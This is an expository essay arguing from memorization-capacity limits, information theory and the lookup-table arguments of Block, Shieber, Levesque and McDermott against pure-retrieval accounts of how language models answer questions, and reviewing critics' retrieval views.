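# Memorization capacity limits as evidence against pure-retrieval accounts of language models

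## Background: parameters, bits and the question of retrieval

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, including answers to questions, translations, software and solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about how the models produce correct answers. One explanation is that the model matches the question to something it stored during training and reads out the answer. The capacity argument against this explanation is that a model can store only a limited number of bits, and a list of everything it answers correctly would need far more, so the model cannot be reading its answers off such a list. Judging this argument requires knowing what a model consists of and what it means to count the bits in it.

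### What a language model is

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. A token can be a whole word or a piece of one. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's GPT-4 handles as three tokens: "met", "aph" and "ysics". Numbers can also be split. GPT-3, an earlier model, processes "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". The set of all tokens a model can handle is its vocabulary.

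Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model answers a question in the same way, by continuing the text that contains the question.

The model computes the probabilities through a long calculation, whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. Their values are set by training. At each training step, the model computes probabilities for the next token of some real text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this first stage, pre-training, as exposure to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In a second stage, post-training,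 developers adjust the parameters further, using more specialised examples or rewards for good outputs.

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and running the model does not involve the training text. This is easiest to see with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The download is a file of numbers with no library of documents, and the model can run without a network connection. If such a model can recite a poem, the numbers must encode the poem in some form.

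### Bits and entropy

The information stored in a model can be measured in bits, a unit that comes from the engineer Claude Shannon. His *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) measured information by the number of possibilities a message rules out. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a switch with two positions can store one bit. Two switches have four joint positions and store two bits, and three switches have eight and store three. In general, a choice among M equally likely options carries log₂ M bits. One symbol from a teletype with 32 equally likely symbols therefore carries 5 bits, and a random decimal digit carries about 3⅓.

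A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, each with the same chance, carries 11 bits. This is because 2,048 is 2 multiplied by itself eleven times, so eleven yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the remaining candidates, will always find the token. A sequence of 64 such tokens carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses these same sizes to build artificial training data. For N sequences of S tokens each, from a vocabulary of V tokens, the total is N × S × log₂ V, so a thousand sequences come to 704,000 bits. Random data are convenient here because no token helps to predict any other and the total is exact.

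Real text is uneven. Some tokens are far more likely than others, and a likely token carries less information when it turns up. Entropy is the average, over all the options, of the information that each one carries:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each option in turn. Shannon works through a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. Its entropy is 1¾ bits per letter, against 2 bits if all four were equally likely. One can reach that average with the code 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D, which spends one digit on the commonest letter and three on each of the rarest. Every letter gets exactly −log₂ p digits. No code that allows perfect recovery of the message does better on average.

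### Why good prediction is compression

The same relation holds for whole texts, so any language model can be used to compress them. Shannon showed why informally in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and wrote a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each wrong one. The person guessed 89 of the 129 letters correctly, counting spaces. An identical twin who always made the same guesses could restore the original from the dashes and the 40 remaining letters. A better guesser would leave fewer letters to send.

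Two copies of a language model can take the place of the twins, using a method called arithmetic coding to turn the model's probabilities into a code. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the text "AIXI". The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. A has probability 0.45 and gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The method then divides that stretch among the possible second letters in the same way, and repeats this step for each letter to the end of the text. After an A, the letter I has probability 0.6 and gets the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36, which is 0.27 wide. The width of the last stretch is the product of all the letters' probabilities, which is the probability p that the model gives to the whole text.

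Any number inside that last stretch identifies the text, because a decoder with the same model can divide the interval in the same order and read off the letters. Each further binary digit of a number halves the range it can lie in, so pinning down a stretch of width p takes about −log₂ p digits. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) put the limit at −log₂ p + 2 bits, with the two extra bits added once per text, not once per token. A token adds one bit to the code if the model gives it probability 1/2, 11 bits at probability 1/2,048, and about a seventieth of a bit at 0.99.

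Pre-training minimises the log-loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the training text. Delétang and colleagues point out that this sum is the length of the text when the model is used to compress it. Converting a compressor into a predictor is less reliable. Mazor and colleagues prove that a compressor yields an equally good predictor if its codes keep the texts in alphabetical order. Without that condition, the conversion can fail badly, at least if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as cryptographers widely assume. This does not affect counting the bits in a model, which only requires converting a predictor into a compressor.

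However, the receiver must already have the model. Delétang and colleagues compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia with Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A short code may only mean that the information is stored in the weights rather than in the message.

Random data has no patterns to compress, so it can be used to measure how much a model memorizes. If an untrained model gives all 2,048 tokens equal probability, a random sequence of 64 tokens takes 704 bits to encode. If training on this sequence raises the probability of each correct token to ½, the sequence takes only 64 bits. General skill can't explain the reduction because the tokens are random, so the other 640 bits must be in the weights. Morris and colleagues measure memorization by a similar subtraction.

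A language model's storage capacity is the most bits of information about its training data that its parameters can hold. Experiments have put this at roughly two to four bits per parameter, which is less than the disk space the parameters take up. For example, one model that Morris and colleagues mention has 8 billion parameters and fills around 32 gigabytes, or 32 bits per parameter.

### A phone number and a sum

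A ten-digit phone number with no pattern carries about 33 bits, or about 3⅓ bits per digit, and knowing about telephones or the number's owner does not make it shorter. Anyone who can recite the number must have stored it. By contrast, a person who has learned to add column by column can work out that 347 + 586 = 933 without having seen that sum before. Memorizing means storing a particular item, while generalizing means learning something that also gives right answers for items that were not in the training material.

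The space needed to store unrelated facts grows with their number, while a procedure can stay the same size however many cases it covers. A thousand unrelated phone numbers take a thousand times the space of one, but a single procedure adds all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. In the extreme case, as Shannon pointed out in 1948, sending the digits of π requires no channel capacity, because a machine at the receiving end can compute them.

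Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, distinguish rules from facts. They want a network to learn a rule for addition rather than store every sum, but they expect it must memorize the capital of France. The English past tense requires both, since "jumped" follows a rule and "went" is an exception. In their mathematical model of learning, a fixed rule determines some of the training labels and coin flips determine the rest. They use the training examples to test whether the network has memorized the random labels, and new inputs to test whether it has learned the rule.

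New inputs matter because a person can either calculate a sum or recall it, whereas a phone number can only be recalled. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* observes that schoolchildren memorize multiplication tables even though a rule generates every entry. For 7 × 8, the memorized table and the rule give the same answer. For 13 × 12, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes, a table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry, so the rule is needed. Morris and colleagues raise the same difficulty with 2 to the power of 100, a number of 31 digits. If a model prints it correctly, the digits may come from a page in the training text or from a calculation, and the output alone is not enough to determine which.

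The essay reviews evidence that networks memorize part of their training data and still generalize well, and that memorizing rare exceptions can even keep them from distorting a general rule. Finding some memorized text in a model is therefore weak evidence about how it does arithmetic.

### Retrieval from the weights

"Retrieval" here means recall from the weights. Engineers also use the word for looking things up with a search engine or database attached to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access and other components. Developers also connect models to outside databases of recent facts to keep them current without a full retraining. A system can look up a train time on the web, and the number of its parameters doesn't limit how much it can find there. The capacity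 argument concerns only what a model can do with its weights and the text it is given.

The simplest thing the weights could contain is a lookup table, which stores a separate entry for each input and returns it with no further computation. A retrieval account explains a model's correct answers by a match between the input and stored material, and it is "pure" if only read-out follows the match. Depending on the account, the stored material ranges from complete answers to patterns with open slots. Millière and Buckner suggest treating the bluntest version, on which a language model is only an enormous memory, as a null hypothesis to hold until evidence refutes it. The capacity argument is one attempt to refute it.

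A model cannot be a lookup table that is too large to fit in its weights, but it could still look up parts of its answers in a smaller table. For example, the hundred one-digit sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 fit in fewer than 500 bits, and together with a procedure for carrying, they are enough to produce all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. A model built this way would look something up at every column and still give answers that nobody had stored in it. A limit on stored bits might therefore show that a model does not look up its answers, or only that it does not store them one by one.

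## The size argument against lookup tables before language models

Linguists and philosophers counted the entries in imaginary lookup tables decades before large language models existed. In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), George Miller and Noam Chomsky argued that because people produce and understand an unlimited variety of new sentences, they must work quite differently from an automaton that lists the grammatical sentences it hears. They called this example trivial and used it only to illustrate the kind of argument they had in mind.

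The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, cites an estimate from a 1960 book by Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram that English has around 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Nobody can learn English by collecting its sentences, because someone who heard a new one every second for a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, would still miss nearly all of them. Block, however, imagined a machine that got its list of sentences in some other way.

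### Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block asked whether passing could ever be enough to show intelligence, by which he meant having any thought or reason at all. Because judges can be gullible, he replaced the judge with a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that meets this definition but, he argued, has no intelligence.

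The thought experiment starts with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has finitely many words. A huge team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

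Block also described a version that stores conversations as a tree. Each possible remark by the judge is a branch, and the programmers write one reply for each branch. This saves space because conversations that start the same way share their opening. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said, so later authors often call the device the Aunt Bertha machine. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956, pointing out that a machine with a complete dictionary of arbitrary responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking.

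Block's machine can converse for an hour as sensibly as a person on any subject, but he judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun beforehand. Block concluded that no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence, and that the processing behind the behaviour matters too. He called this view psychologism.

Block also raised the obvious objection about size. If only 10¹⁵ of the 10³⁰ twenty-word sentences make sense, and an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that it didn't matter whether anyone could build the machine, because he was attacking a definition, and a definition fails if an exception is even logically possible.

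Block also gave reasons why such a machine might be physically possible after all. Matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that a small tape could hold an unlimited amount. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. Real people get bored and misread things, so the machine would not need to be perfect. It might combine a small tree with tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. But Block accepted that tricks only postpone the explosion in size, since the purpose of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence.

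### How much conversation the universe can store

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber granted that Block's machine is logically possible, but asked how long a test it could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. The capacity argument about language models is similar, but it considers how much a model's weights can store rather than how much the universe can.

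A judge sees only the conversations that actually take place, and storing those few would take little space, so the size argument needs a reason why the machine must have entries for all the others. Shieber's answer is that the judge's questions are a sample of those that could have been asked. Suppose a machine has a general capacity to converse if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If it lacks that capacity, the chance that it still does well on more than three quarters of k randomly chosen sequences is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000 tests.

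The judge has to sample conversations fairly. A judge who keeps to topics the builders prepared for learns very little, which is why Shieber distrusts published transcripts and demonstrations. If the sampling is fair, good results show that the machine can handle a large share of the conversations nobody tried, and a machine that works by memorizing must have stored that share. Storing only half of the conversations hardly helps, because halving the table shrinks it only as much as shortening each conversation by one bit would.

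The rest is counting. Remarks that carry n bits of information can take about 2ⁿ different forms. If the table spends even one bit on each, a store of M bits can cover at most log₂ M bits of talk. Shieber takes English to carry about one bit per letter, a figure based on Shannon's work, and allows five letters to a word. At 200 words a minute, speech then carries about 16.7 bits per second. In the calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), the longest test that a spherical store can support is

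t = log₂(αr³) / β

where r is the radius of the store, α is the number of bits that fit in a sphere of radius one, and β is the 16.7 bits per second.

For α, Shieber assumes one bit in every cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length. Storing information more densely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. His 2007 estimate for the whole universe was 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The logarithm of that is about 670 bits, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. The 2014 version uses a better figure for the size of the universe and drops the rounding. The logarithm is then about 610 bits, which takes 36.6 seconds to say at 16.7 bits per second.

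A store that large would be useless in practice, because a signal would need billions of years to fetch an answer from its far side. The machine can only use the part of its store that a signal can reach during the conversation. Shieber therefore cuts the radius to the distance that light travels in the length of the test and calculates again. The result settles at about 27 seconds. His calculations also cover smaller stores:

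| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The universe | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| The region that light can cross during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| The same sphere, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Only the last row uses a density that resembles real hardware. It allows about nineteen words.

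The differences are small because the length of conversation grows only with the logarithm of storage capacity. A store with ten times the radius has a thousand times the volume, but this adds only ten bits of conversation, or 0.6 seconds. Shieber also considers the possibility that he has underestimated the universe's capacity by a thousand orders of magnitude, so that it could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits. The machine could then manage about 800 words, or only four minutes of talk. Block's infinitely divisible matter doesn't help either, because the holographic principle, a result from research on quantum gravity, says that the surface area of a region limits the information inside it, however finely its matter divides. This limit lowers the estimate for the universe to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

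In his 2015 blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber described his result as a limit of "no more than a few seconds, which is no Turing Test at all". This fits the last row of the table better than the 27-second figure. With either limit, his calculation rules out the hour-long machine by a wide margin.

The size argument rules out only a machine that uses separate space for each conversation. In 2007, Shieber wrote that he had answered Block's argument against the Turing Test but had not proved that passing the test is enough for intelligence. Some other argument might still show that it is not.

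### Adding and looking up

Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) used the size argument against a different thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined himself in a room with a large book. People pass in messages in Chinese, which he cannot read, and he follows the book to write replies that a native speaker would accept. Searle concluded that someone can produce the right behaviour without understanding. Levesque, a computer scientist, thought that Searle's argument depended on what the book contained. Nobody knows what a book for Chinese would have to contain, so he switched to a task that everyone understands.

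In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who does not know how to add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return each list's sum. The person uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on through the list, then copies out the sum printed there, a number of up to twelve digits. Levesque agrees with Searle that a person who does this is not adding.

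But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. In 2009 he estimated that the most anyone could store was about 10²⁰ numbers, which is enough for the sums of two ten-digit numbers. A partial Book A would not help either, because with 10²⁰ entries filled in, the chance that it includes a random list is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

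Book B is closer to a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, each written with two digits, and four short procedures:

- PROC1 looks up two digits in the table.
- PROC2 adds a single digit to a three-digit number, using PROC1 three times.
- PROC3 goes down a column of twenty digits, using PROC2 to add each one to a running total.
- PROC4 works through the ten columns from right to left. It uses PROC3 on each column, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the other two.

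To add 7 to 158 with PROC2, for example, the person looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, so the last digit of the answer is 5. They then look up the 1 from 15 with the middle digit of 158 and find 06, so the middle digit of the answer is 6. Finally, they look up the 0 from 06 with the first digit of 158 and find 01, so the answer is 165. Adding a full list takes 600 lookups in a table of a hundred entries. Levesque says anyone who learns this book has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and do not realise what the procedures are for.

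Book A looks up and Book B adds, but Levesque shows that the size of their tables is not what makes the difference. He does this by making Book B's table bigger. Book D works like Book B but takes the columns two at a time, with a table of 100 by 100, which is the same method in base 100. In Book C, the person has a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. They feed it the running total and the next number on the list, twenty times over, and keep track of what carries. Levesque counts this as adding too, in base ten billion. Someone who adds in binary needs a table of only two by two.

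If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person could use the device from Book C once and copy out the answer. Levesque would not say that they know how to add, even if they had memorized all 10²⁰ sums. The table is the same as in Book C, so its size cannot explain the different verdict.

He explains it by asking whether the method extends to other lists. Strictly, the person with Book B knows only how to add twenty ten-digit numbers. He thinks people are willing to call this "knowing how to add" because they can see how little would have to change for longer lists or longer numbers. With a few hundred numbers in the list, a column's total would outgrow the three digits that PROC3 allows, but Levesque estimates that a general version of Book B would need perhaps one more page. Book A has a fixed number of pages and contains nothing that could be extended, and using the device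 once gives no indication of what to do with a third number.

This test has a weakness, because it depends on how easily someone who already knows what addition is could adapt the book. A person who only follows instructions might be stuck with either book when a twenty-first number arrives. Still, the test shows that Book B uses the same pieces to answer every list, which a count of entries misses.

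Levesque thinks no book, however devious, could get the sums right without adding. Once the table of answers is too large to store, he argues, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. If that works for any list, he considers it addition, however strange the method. He compares it to a method that Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published in 1962, which is still called multiplication even though it looks little like the school method and takes far fewer steps on long numbers.

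For arithmetic this is convincing, because the right answer has an exact definition and any method that always reaches it computes the sum. Levesque then applies the conclusion to the Chinese Room, arguing that if nobody can fake adding twenty numbers, nobody can fake unrestricted conversation in Chinese, which is far more complex. This step is much weaker, because conversation has no exact definition of a right answer, and it is far from obvious which ways of taking sentences apart would amount to understanding them. Levesque admits that at present people can give only a vague account of what the book for Chinese would contain.

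### From "no such table" to "it understands"

Shieber and Levesque both rely on how fast a lookup table grows. If a conversation carries n bits, the table needs about 2ⁿ entries, so doubling the length of the conversation squares the size of the table. This exponential growth is much faster than polynomial growth. A program whose memory grew as n², for instance, would need four times as much memory for a conversation twice as long.

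Shieber includes this distinction in what he calls the compact conception of intelligence, under which a machine is intelligent if it has a general capacity to converse sensibly and its storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. His physical argument shows that any real machine with this capacity, in tests of a minute or more, meets the storage condition. The claim that such a machine is therefore intelligent is a separate premise, which the physical argument does not establish.

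The premise has some merit, since the natural explanation for a small program that converses well on any subject is that it has concepts and can learn and reason. But it also has an odd consequence. If two programs would give identical replies to every possible question, but one is compact and the other is a giant table, the premise implies that only the compact one has a mind, because of how their storage grows. One can accept all of Shieber's figures and still hesitate to accept that. Complexity theory, the study of the resources that computations need, does not settle the matter either, because no one has proved how much memory a program needs to pass the test.

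Block had considered an amendment of this kind in 1981. He pointed out that anyone who adds a condition about storage or search has agreed that a machine's inner workings matter, which was his thesis. He also doubted that the amendment would work, because a computer could imitate a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and for many kinds of equation this would involve no exponential explosion. Block thought that such a machine was arguably unintelligent too. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that his own claims about such simulations went too far.

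Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions the part of Block's argument that Shieber and Levesque had accepted, namely that the giant table would be mindless. McDermott, also a computer scientist, asks the reader not to rule out a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, with everything a mind has except perhaps conscious experience. The program would run in a loop, reading the judge's message, working out a reply from what it knows and updating its knowledge.

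Software that translates programs into machine code often "unrolls" such loops to make them faster, writing out several passes in a row instead of sending the computer back to the start each time. Since the test lasts an hour and each message has a maximum length, one could in principle unroll Aunt Bertha's loop completely, with a separate branch for every message the judge might send. The result is Block's table, a vast tree of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that". No step of the unrolling changes how the program behaves, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program's mind would disappear. He concludes that nobody is entitled to dismiss the table as mindless.

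McDermott thinks people dismiss it because they picture a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, and then treat the clerk as the thing that might have a mind. He thinks the proper comparison is between a person and the whole table.

The weak point is the unrolling, because the software has to work out Aunt Bertha's replies to every possible conversation beforehand. During the test, the machine only has to find the right branch. A critic can say that the thinking took place during the construction, and that a series of small changes can add up to a large one. McDermott considers a similar objection, that the changes replace real thinking with mere dispositions to reply. He answers that in a test of fixed length, a finite though enormous list of dispositions can capture everything that a mental state amounts to. Block would not accept this. He held that the same table would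 be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because the processing is too simple. The size of the table is irrelevant to their disagreement, which is about whether a mind requires a certain kind of processing during the conversation.

They do agree that the table would be enormous. McDermott limits the judge to messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 commonest words. This still allows about 10³⁶⁷ messages at a single turn, while the observable universe has only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck-sized cubes. For an interview of fifty exchanges he puts the tree at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. (Fifty factors of 10³⁶⁷ would make it nearer 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but nobody is going to build either.)

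He also discusses a way to shrink the tree. Suppose the judge types, "My name is Pradeep", and warns that a question about the name will follow. The full tree needs separate branches for Pradeep, Michio, Fred and so on, although they differ only in the name. A program with a register, or storage slot, needs only one branch, because it can store whatever name the judge gives and copy it into the reply later.

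McDermott bans registers from the thought experiment because Block's argument is about a machine that stores everything and does nothing clever. He doubts that registers and similar tricks would significantly reduce the figure of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. He argues that programmers would have to work seriously on grammar, meaning and how people move between topics to shrink the tree enough, and that the result would no longer be a trivial program.

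## What retrieval accounts of language models claim

The best-known critics who describe language models in terms of retrieval impose nothing like McDermott's ban on registers. They let the model do some work after it has found a match, and the more work they allow, the less the model has to store. Four accounts cover the range, listed here from the strongest claim to the weakest:

| Account | What the weights store | How an input finds its match | What follows the match | Memory grows with |
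|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | An answer for each input | The input is identical to an entry | Read-out | Inputs |
| Nearest example | Some examples with their answers | A measure of similarity picks the closest one | Read-out | Examples |
| Template | Patterns with open slots | The fixed words of the input fit a pattern | The model fills the slots from the input | Templates |
| Fragment | Pieces smaller than a whole solution | Each part of the input finds its own piece | The model combines the pieces | Fragments, plus the rules for combining them |

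Only the lookup-table and nearest-example accounts are pure.

### One word problem on each account

Suppose someone types, "Priya has 347 stamps and buys 586 more. How many does she have now?" On the lookup-table account, the weights contain an entry for exactly this text, and the model reads out 933. The same question about Omar, or about marbles, needs another entry. With a thousand names, a thousand kinds of object and all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, this one wording needs 810 billion entries. The sums range from 200 to 1,998, so each answer needs about 11 bits and the whole table needs about 9 trillion bits.

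On the nearest-example account, the model stores only some problems and answers each question with the answer to the most similar stored problem. This works well when similar questions have the same answer. One stored example might be enough to answer dozens of different phrasings of a question about the capital of France. It works less well for arithmetic, where changing a number usually changes the answer. If the closest stored problem has Priya buying 585 stamps, the model gives that problem's answer, 932, which is wrong for the question asked. The model can ignore names and objects, but it still needs an example for each different pair of numbers.

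The nearest-example account explains something only if its defenders fix the measure of similarity beforehand and count the memory it takes up. Otherwise, they could choose a measure that groups problems by their sums, so that one example would serve for both Priya's problem and 346 + 587, which also makes 933. But grouping problems this way requires doing the addition.

According to the template account, the model stores something like "[name] has [a] [objects] and buys [b] more", with an instruction to answer a + b. It copies 347 and 586 into the slots for a and b. One template covers all 810 billion problems, but it does not contain the sum, 933, so the model still needs a way to get it. It could use a table of 810,000 sums, which would take about 9 million bits, or a procedure that works column by column. The template account does not specify which, so it does not settle whether the model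 can calculate.

On the fragment account, the model stores smaller pieces. One links "buys more" to addition, and others are one-digit sums such as 7 + 6 = 13. The model looks up 7 + 6, writes 3 and carries 1. It then adds 4, 8 and the carried 1 to get 13, writes 3 and carries 1 again, and finishes with 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Levesque's Book B works this way, and he called it adding. A small number of fragments can cover many cases, because a hundred of them in chains of ten allow up to 10²⁰ combinations. The model also has to store the rules for combining them, since one-digit sums without carrying would give the wrong answer here.

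### Which accounts the critics hold

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns exactly what someone put into it, but Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that a language model rebuilds a continuation word by word from probabilities, so it is not guaranteed to memorize a complete answer. He therefore rejects the lookup-table account. He writes that the models naturally "mix and match", which puts him closest to the fragment account.

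He also calls them "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, and Kambhampati estimates that the model behind the first ChatGPT used about the previous 3,000 tokens. The comparison cannot extend to storage. Traditional n-gram models keep a table of the sequences in their training text, but even a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens allows about 10⁹⁹³⁴ sequences of 3,000 tokens, so practically every long prompt would be missing from the table.

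Kambhampati's main evidence comes from planning. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved about 30% of the problems his group set in Blocks World, a standard task about rearranging stacks of blocks. When the group disguised the names of the actions and objects, GPT-4's score collapsed, while ordinary planning software still solved the problems easily. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had no general procedure for planning. It does not show which retrieval account is right, because unfamiliar names would disrupt a search for similar examples, for templates or for fragments.

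He grants that models are good at supplying the knowledge a plan needs, such as what each action requires and achieves. He doubts that they can combine this knowledge into a plan when the steps interfere with one another, though he allows that a model may sometimes have seen a closely matching problem. He also argues that if extra training on planning problems raised a model's score, planning would merely have become retrieval from memory. This argument is harder to accept, because it means a better score could never count against retrieval. One would need other evidence, such as the disguised names or an estimate of how much the model could have stored.

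François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, holds a view closer to the template account. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, an October 2023 essay on his blog *Sparks in the Wind*, he compared a language model to a database that stores programs as well as facts. If a user asks for a poem to be rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, Chollet says, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are a key that locates a program, and Shakespeare's name and the poem are its inputs.

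Chollet uses "program" to mean a function on vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. An older system, word2vec, learned simple functions of this kind. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Chollet thinks that large models contain millions of far more complex functions. He also describes the model's store as continuous, so the points between stored items are usable too. People can therefore retrieve more than what training stored, although some of it will be false or meaningless.

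*LLMs as a Repository of Vector Programs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2024) quotes a shorter statement of the idea, that models "fetch the program that your prompt maps to" and execute it on the input. This account explains a model's output mostly by the program's execution. A program can carry out any computation, so a store of programs that run on new inputs has little in common with a store of answers. Chollet offers this account as one mental model among several.

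Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities and without reference to meaning. Taken literally, this is a fragment account. But their main argument is that language pairs forms with meanings and the training text supplies only the forms, so readers supply the coherence and intention they find in the output. This could be true even of a model that stored no sequences, so measuring how many bits a model can memorize cannot settle it. They discuss the reproduction of training text separately, as a privacy risk.

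Emily Bender, the linguist who was the paper's lead author, has since described machine learning in terms that fit a lookup table even less well. Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that statistical methods extract patterns from training data and use them on inputs that were not in the data. In her slides for a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, she repeats an earlier argument that even an intelligent learner with access only to form would learn only patterns in form.

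She has also made a stronger claim, saying in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance" (reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). As a statement about accuracy this is wrong, since models answer many kinds of question correctly far more often than random guessing would. She may mean that truth is not the goal of text prediction, which is compatible with high accuracy. That fits pre-training better than post-training, which can reward correct answers. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) similarly replies that the parrot label described models trained only to predict text and does not fit current ones. This difference in training matters little for how much a model can store, because post-training adds no parameters.

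Other popular comparisons also describe something weaker than a lookup table. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) lists several, including the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web. A blurry image has lost detail, so no one could read exact entries from it. A statistician's talk from March 2026, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, has the subtitle "Generative AI as Information Retrieval and Synthesis", which adds synthesis to retrieval. An argument against the lookup table alone does not refute any of these views.

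### Pattern matching without the "mere"

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, agree that language models match patterns but object to the idea that this makes the models shallow. In a talk abstract, Lupyan (2026) argues that people underestimate pattern matching when they think of it as fragile and dependent on exactly the right training data.

The paper's evidence comes from texts in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most content words, such as nouns and verbs, with invented strings. They kept the word order, grammatical words, and endings such as -ing and -ed, then asked models to translate the result into English. In one passage from an unpublished text, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" came back as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". The sentence alone could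 mean almost anything, but the rest of the passage narrowed it down, even though it was also full of invented words.

Another test used a football report on the day it appeared, too late for it to be in any training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards". But it named the wrong teams and described seven years of mediocrity as "steady growth".

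A lookup table would have no entry for this text. A model that read out its nearest stored example would give some other football report, with other figures. The template account does better, since the numbers come from the input and the missing words often appear beside such numbers. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give a similar explanation, drawing on the linguist Adele Goldberg, who holds that people learn a language as a large stock of patterns. Some are fixed idioms, some have a gap, like "to jog ___ memory", and some are as general as a subject, a verb and two objects. Several patterns together can determine a meaning that no single one does, so the explanation also needs a way to combine patterns, as in the fragment account.

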